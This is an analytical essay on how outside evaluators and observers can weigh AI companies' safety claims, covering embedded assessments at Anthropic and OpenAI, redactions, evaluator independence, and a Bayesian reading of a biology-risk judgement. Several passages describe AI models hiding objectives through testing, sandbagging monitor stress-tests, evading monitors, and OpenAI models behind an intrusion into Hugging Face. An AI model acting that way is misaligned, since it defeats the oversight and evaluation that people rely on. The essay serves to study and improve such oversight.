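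METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is an example of what this kind of access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from mid-August, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

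METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. One analysis based on Anthropic's benchmark index gave 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when models from other developers were included. Outsiders with deep access can therefore still be very unsure how fast a company is progressing, partly because the company is unsure too.

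According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's post. That right is broad because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. METR's main protection was its own right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

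METR's disclosures about redactions are informative because they vary. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. In its November assessment, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, so readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement.

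Some outsiders want to see the evidence themselves. On 4 December, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in confidence and requested a reply by 11 December. The company had declined an earlier request. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argues that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent the company from showing it to a parliamentary committee. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing redacted audits while giving full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

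### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Altman promised on X that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

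The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the arrangements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, safety documents and past transcripts |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including the pace of AI research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work |
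| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what staff say | One report, with nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

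In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps readers by turning a casual remark into an official statement that OpenAI has to stand behind, but it also lets the company keep an embarrassing remark out of the report. Apollo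 may still reveal that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

Assessors may find it hard to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which could discourage employees from reporting problems quietly. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

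Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because they arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased OpenAI model, the public report would leave it out, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see it in the full version. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

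### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Amodei has compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff for the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

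Gyges wrote in September, two months before METR published its finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold by July. Suppose an observer had thought it 50% likely that METR was too close to Anthropic to contradict it on something important. If a compromised evaluator would publish such a finding 10% of the time and an independent one 40%, the observer should lower that probability to 20%. The finding doesn't resolve the concern about power, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Observers should watch whether evaluators keep their access after an unfavourable report.

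Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests another way to judge evaluators: have them publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on its methods, but not the prompts or code METR used. Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that auditors can verify much yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence.

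### When two opinions count as one

A second evaluator adds much less if it relies on the same company information as the first. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in 2025, METR's evidence included sample data from Anthropic's own tests and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions that its assessment depended on, and it couldn't publish the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the February 2026 risk report, also drew on an internal review and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. If the company's records had omitted something important, its internal reviewers and METR could both have missed it.

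Suppose that if a system is dangerous, the company's records contain signs of the danger 62.5% of the time, and an evaluator who reads those records notices the signs 80% of the time. One evaluator then catches half of all dangerous systems. If no evaluator ever raises a false alarm, an undecided observer should respond to favourable reports as follows:

| Who reports finding no danger | Chance that all of them would miss a real danger | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the system is safe |
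|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Two evaluators with the same records | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| A very large number with the same records | 37.5% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Two evaluators with separate evidence | 25% | 4 | 80% |

Two evaluators with separate sources of evidence can do better than any number who read the same records. Hugging Face had a separate source when it detected the intrusion into its own systems, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's four assessors will cover more ground by examining different subjects, but a favourable report from one will do little to confirm a favourable report from another.

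### What tests of behaviour cannot show

Evaluators who can only observe a model's behaviour may be unable to verify some safety claims. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has some ability, or measure its bias, but can't establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same results as one that never had one. They call an assurance "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though such an assurance may still be true.

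The objection shows that such tests can't prove that a model has no hidden objective, but they can still provide evidence. If a model with a hidden objective would conceal it in every test with probability $h$, and a model without one always passes, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of $1/h$ in favour of no hidden objective. That ratio is 4 if the concealment would succeed 25% of the time, but only 1.05 if it would succeed 95% of the time. Nobody knows $h$, but it probably rises as models get better at recognising tests, so a clean record may become weaker evidence as the danger grows.

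A developer can make a more believable claim by asserting that its monitors would catch a model acting on a hidden objective, rather than that the model has no such objective. Evaluators can test this by telling the model to evade the monitors and counting how often it succeeds. OpenAI and METR have carried out one exercise to stress-test monitors and plan another. This approach doesn't require anyone to know the model's motives, but a model could mislead the testers by deliberately doing badly. Seth and Sankarapu accept that controls on a model's actions help, but object that the controls only compensate for a tendency whose cause inside the model remains unknown.

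Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. They cite research in which linear probes, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe catches 95%, a clean result is about $0.99/0.05 = 20$ times as likely from an honest response as from a deceptive one. But someone has to test the probe on known examples of deception first, and it may work less well on a new model that deceives differently. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the question, and most outside evaluators lack the access to use them. Goodfire will have such access at OpenAI, but the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

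## How would an observer weigh one real assurance, step by step?

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two risk thresholds for biology. Mowshowitz accepted this judgement, although he accused the company of dishonesty about another threshold in the same system card. An observer can apply Bayes' rule once to work out how far to believe Anthropic's judgement, but nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the numbers.

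### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic defined both thresholds in its September card for Mythos 5.1. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing *novel* weapons of this kind. A well-funded team could then use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, instead of having to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

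The assurance is therefore narrower than "safe on biology". As a precaution, Anthropic has treated its recent top models as crossing CB-1, and the November judgement does not contradict this. In August, Anthropic reported that it had updated the threshold for novel weapons since its previous risk report.

Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence from the November card. Teams had 16 hours to solve a problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model also cited research that was only superficially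 relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work.

The feasibility scores are the most relevant of these results because CB-2 concerns a complete weapon that works, while the time saved shows only that the model is useful. An exercise in the September card was less reassuring, because graders could not reliably tell plans by teams with a specialist from plans by teams with a general microbiologist. The best generalist team also beat a specialist team on every measure. Those specialists had PhDs but were not world leaders, and their task was to protect a crop from a disease.

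Mowshowitz thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but he complained that Anthropic hadn't said what score would have. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and cause a sudden jump in what they can do, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

### The calculation

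The probabilities from here on are illustrative. Suppose that before hearing from Anthropic, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. If it didn't, they think Anthropic would say so 95% of the time, and would otherwise hold back out of caution. Let $f$ be the probability that Anthropic would make the same statement even if the model had crossed. Then

$$P(\text{crossed} \mid \text{statement}) = \frac{0.1f}{0.1f + 0.9 \times 0.95}$$

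If $f$ is 80%, the chance of a crossing falls from 10% to 8.6%. If $f$ is 40%, it falls to 4.5%, and if $f$ is 20%, to 2.3%. The 95% figure matters much less. Lowering it to 80% would raise the middle result only from 4.5% to 5.3%.

An observer could defend 80% by arguing that the tests can hardly distinguish a model just above the threshold from one just below it. The missing pass mark supports this view, and *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 published on the forum LessWrong, does too. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that it depended heavily on subjective ratings, perhaps from fewer than ten experts. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated its help at zero.

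The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model was limited to a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. A model that could cross the threshold with more resources might stay below it in such a test.

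To justify 40%, the observer would need reason to think that the tests usually catch a crossing and that Anthropic usually reports bad results. Experts have found the same weaknesses in several successive models, which suggests that the tests measure something real. Anthropic has also withheld an assurance, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build weapons. In June 2026, it said its judgement that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models, which a company determined to clear every model would have little reason to admit.

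Setting $f$ at 20% would require good outside checking, since a check that exposed half of all false assurances would cut $f$ from 40% to 20%. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before release, but did not test it for biology. For Mythos 5.1, the reviewers on LessWrong found no sign that any outsider had assessed the biological risk. They recommended giving an outside assessor all the private data and letting it publish its conclusions. It would also help if Anthropic announced before the tests what score would count as failing. Without either, a figure between 40% and 80% is easier to defend than 20%.

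### How a critic can agree and still worry

A single value of $f$ hides the problem that Mowshowitz raised, because the tests may be much better at catching some crossings than others. Suppose that two-thirds of the possible crossings would be gradual, with scores creeping up from model to model, and that Anthropic would miss 20% of these. The other third would be sudden, and it would miss 80% of them. The average is 40%, as in the middle case, but the statement affects the two risks very differently:

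| Kind of crossing | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Sudden | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Total | 10% | 4.5% |

The assurance removes more than three-quarters of the risk from gradual change but only about a tenth of the risk from a sudden jump. An observer can therefore accept that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold and still expect the same tests to miss a sudden jump.

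Mythos 5.2 could also cross the threshold without changing, if somebody finds a better way of using it six months after its release, for example by pairing it with other tools that check its ideas. The November judgement describes what a limited number of people could do with the model in 16 hours.

### Distrust leads back to the prior

If Anthropic would make the statement 95% of the time whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, the observer should ignore it and stay at 10%. Distrust of the company is not evidence about the model's biological capabilities, so the observer is left with their prior estimate, which needs evidence of its own. The table shows how much the result depends on that estimate.

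| Prior chance of a crossing | If $f$ = 80% | If $f$ = 40% | If $f$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 26.5% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 17.4% |

Someone who distrusts Anthropic but starts at 10% reaches nearly the same estimate as someone who trusts it but starts at 30%. Two people who seem to be arguing about the company's honesty may instead disagree about how close AI is to replacing a weapons expert.

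One way to get a prior is from the expected pace of progress. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that at least one of Anthropic's next seven major models will cross the threshold, and that the risk is the same for each. The risk per model is then

$$1 - 0.5^{1/7} \approx 9.4\%$$

If the observer also thinks there is a 3% chance that Mythos 5.1 had already crossed unnoticed, the prior for its successor is about 12%.

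Other evidence can raise or lower this figure. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the previous model on tasks with checkable answers, which is a reason to raise it, although skill at such tasks may not carry over to inventing a weapon. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) provides a reason to lower it. Three chemistry professors each received plans for making molecules that their own laboratories had worked on but not yet published. Three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, had written the plans, and the professors didn't know which model had written which plan. Two of the professors put the plans at about the level of a new graduate student. The models had only one attempt at each molecule and no access to the literature, so they might do better in normal use.

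Evidence from outside the companies is especially useful for the prior because it doesn't depend on their candour. In 2025 researchers reported that an AI trained on genetic sequences had designed new bacteriophages that worked. The blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in the subject, argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the viruses weren't really novel. The post compares the work to training a chatbot on 134 copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and praising it for writing poetry. The AI that designed the viruses was a specialised system, not a Claude model, so this is only indirect evidence about Mythos 5.2.

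Observers also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic based its judgement partly on the feasibility scores, so an observer who lowers the prior because of those scores, and then lowers it again because Anthropic says the model hasn't crossed the threshold, has counted them twice.

### From a probability to a decision

Taking a precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of the precaution:

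$$p \times L > C$$

Two people can therefore agree on the probability and rightly do different things. Suppose an investor and a regulator both accept the middle figure of 4.5%. The investor owns shares in the developer and would lose $2 million if the model turned out to have crossed the threshold. Insurance against this would cost $200,000, but the expected loss is only about $90,000, so the investor should not buy it.

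The regulator has more at stake. Suppose a crossing would not hurt anyone by itself but would add a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The loss to put in the formula is then $10 billion, which makes the expected loss about $450 million. If $100 million of extra safeguards would prevent the crossing, the regulator should therefore require them.

The investor would buy the insurance only if the probability were above 10%, and the regulator would act only if it were above 1%. With a 10% prior, all three possible results (8.6%, 4.5% and 2.3%) lie between those thresholds, so neither has to decide how far to trust Anthropic. Trust would matter to someone with a 5% threshold. It would also matter to the regulator if the prior were 2%, because the chance of a crossing would be 1.7% if $f$ were 80% but only 0.9% if $f$ were 40%.

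The regulator should count only the loss that existing safeguards would not prevent. Anthropic offers the general public only Fable 5.2, with its safeguards, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. In September, Anthropic also restricted some biological research on Mythos 5.1 while maintaining that the model had not crossed CB-2. The company was following the same rule as the regulator by taking a precaution against something it thought unlikely.

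Safeguards reduce the loss only if they are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. This record covers the same subject as the assurance, but it is more relevant to $L$ than to $f$, because it concerns whether the filters were on rather than how well Anthropic measures its models. Some people may also be trying to misuse the models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said in September that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons.

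Observers can also easily underestimate the burden of a precaution, because much of it falls on people who were never a threat. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A regulator who counted only the developer's expenses would leave out the research that such blocks prevent. The estimate of the harm the precaution is meant to prevent also needs scrutiny, because a large enough harm would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability.

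### Turning a distrusted claim upside down

An assurance is evidence of danger only if the company gives it more often when the danger is real. Some observers treat an assurance from a company they distrust as a sign of danger, but the calculation gives them very little support. Even if Anthropic were certain to make the statement about a model that had crossed, the observer's probability would rise only from 10% to 10.5%.

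A denial can make danger seem more likely when the company rarely issues one. Suppose a company that normally says nothing about a subject announces that a model is harmless. An observer might think the company would do this for 5% of harmless models but 20% of dangerous ones, because with a dangerous model it knows that bad news is about to come out. The announcement would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 31%. Anthropic's biology judgement is different because the company publishes one with each major model.

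Mowshowitz avoided the mistake by judging the biology evidence separately from the card's claims about automated research. He distrusted those claims but found the biology conclusion plausible.

### Warnings after false alarms

The opposite mistake is to stop listening to a source because it has given false alarms. Even a source that gives many can be well worth hearing. In the middle case, Anthropic would announce a crossing for 60% of the models that had crossed and 5% of those that hadn't. The table compares this with a more cautious developer, again using a 10% prior.

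| | Middle case | More cautious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the model has crossed | 60% | 90% |
| Warns if it has not | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of a crossing after a warning | 57% | 25% |
| Chance of a crossing after an assurance | 4.5% | 1.6% |

Three out of four warnings from the cautious developer would be false. But each warning would still raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a crossing from 10% to 25%, and the regulator in the example should act on anything above 1%. The cautious developer's assurances would also be stronger evidence. If the public punishes false alarms, developers will warn less often, and the absence of a warning will be less reassuring.

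After false alarms, the observer should still give the next warning less weight. If a run of them convinced the observer that the cautious developer warns about 60% of harmless models, a new warning would raise the chance of a crossing only to 14%. The warning would be worthless only if the developer warned about harmless models as often as about dangerous ones.

Observers should also check that an alarm was false. When Anthropic added protections for Claude Opus 4, it stated its own uncertainty, and the absence of an attack would not refute that statement. If the protections worked, they may even be the reason no attack happened. A warning was clearly false only if it predicted something specific that did not happen, for reasons unrelated to the response to the warning.

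### When to judge the argument

An observer can avoid some of the need to trust a developer by checking whether the published evidence supports its conclusion. A reader who understands biology can decide for themselves whether feasibility scores of 3 out of 10 or lower support "not crossed". They still have to trust Anthropic to have reported the scores accurately and left out nothing important, so this check reduces their dependence on the company's skill much more than on its candour.

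This works best when the evidence has some support outside the company. The three chemistry professors are named, so they could publicly object if Anthropic had misquoted them, although Anthropic decided to run the tests and publish them. It also works better when the author has said what result would change the conclusion, which Anthropic did not do.

Readers who don't know the subject are often better off judging the source than the argument. A skilled writer can make a bad argument about virology sound convincing, and most people would not notice which tests were missing. They can more easily find out whether people who have criticized the company on other subjects accept its conclusion on this one. Agreement between Mowshowitz and the reviewers on LessWrong is useful evidence of this kind, but it is weaker than two independent confirmations because both relied on what Anthropic chose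 to publish.

A reader who has checked an argument thoroughly should give little extra weight to the author's belief in it, unless the author also has private evidence, as Anthropic does. If the argument turns out to be weak, the reader should usually return to their prior rather than conclude that the claim is false. They could count the weak argument as evidence against the claim if a company with good evidence would certainly have published it. But in biology a company can have an innocent reason for leaving gaps, because a full account of where the model succeeded and failed might help somebody build a weapon.
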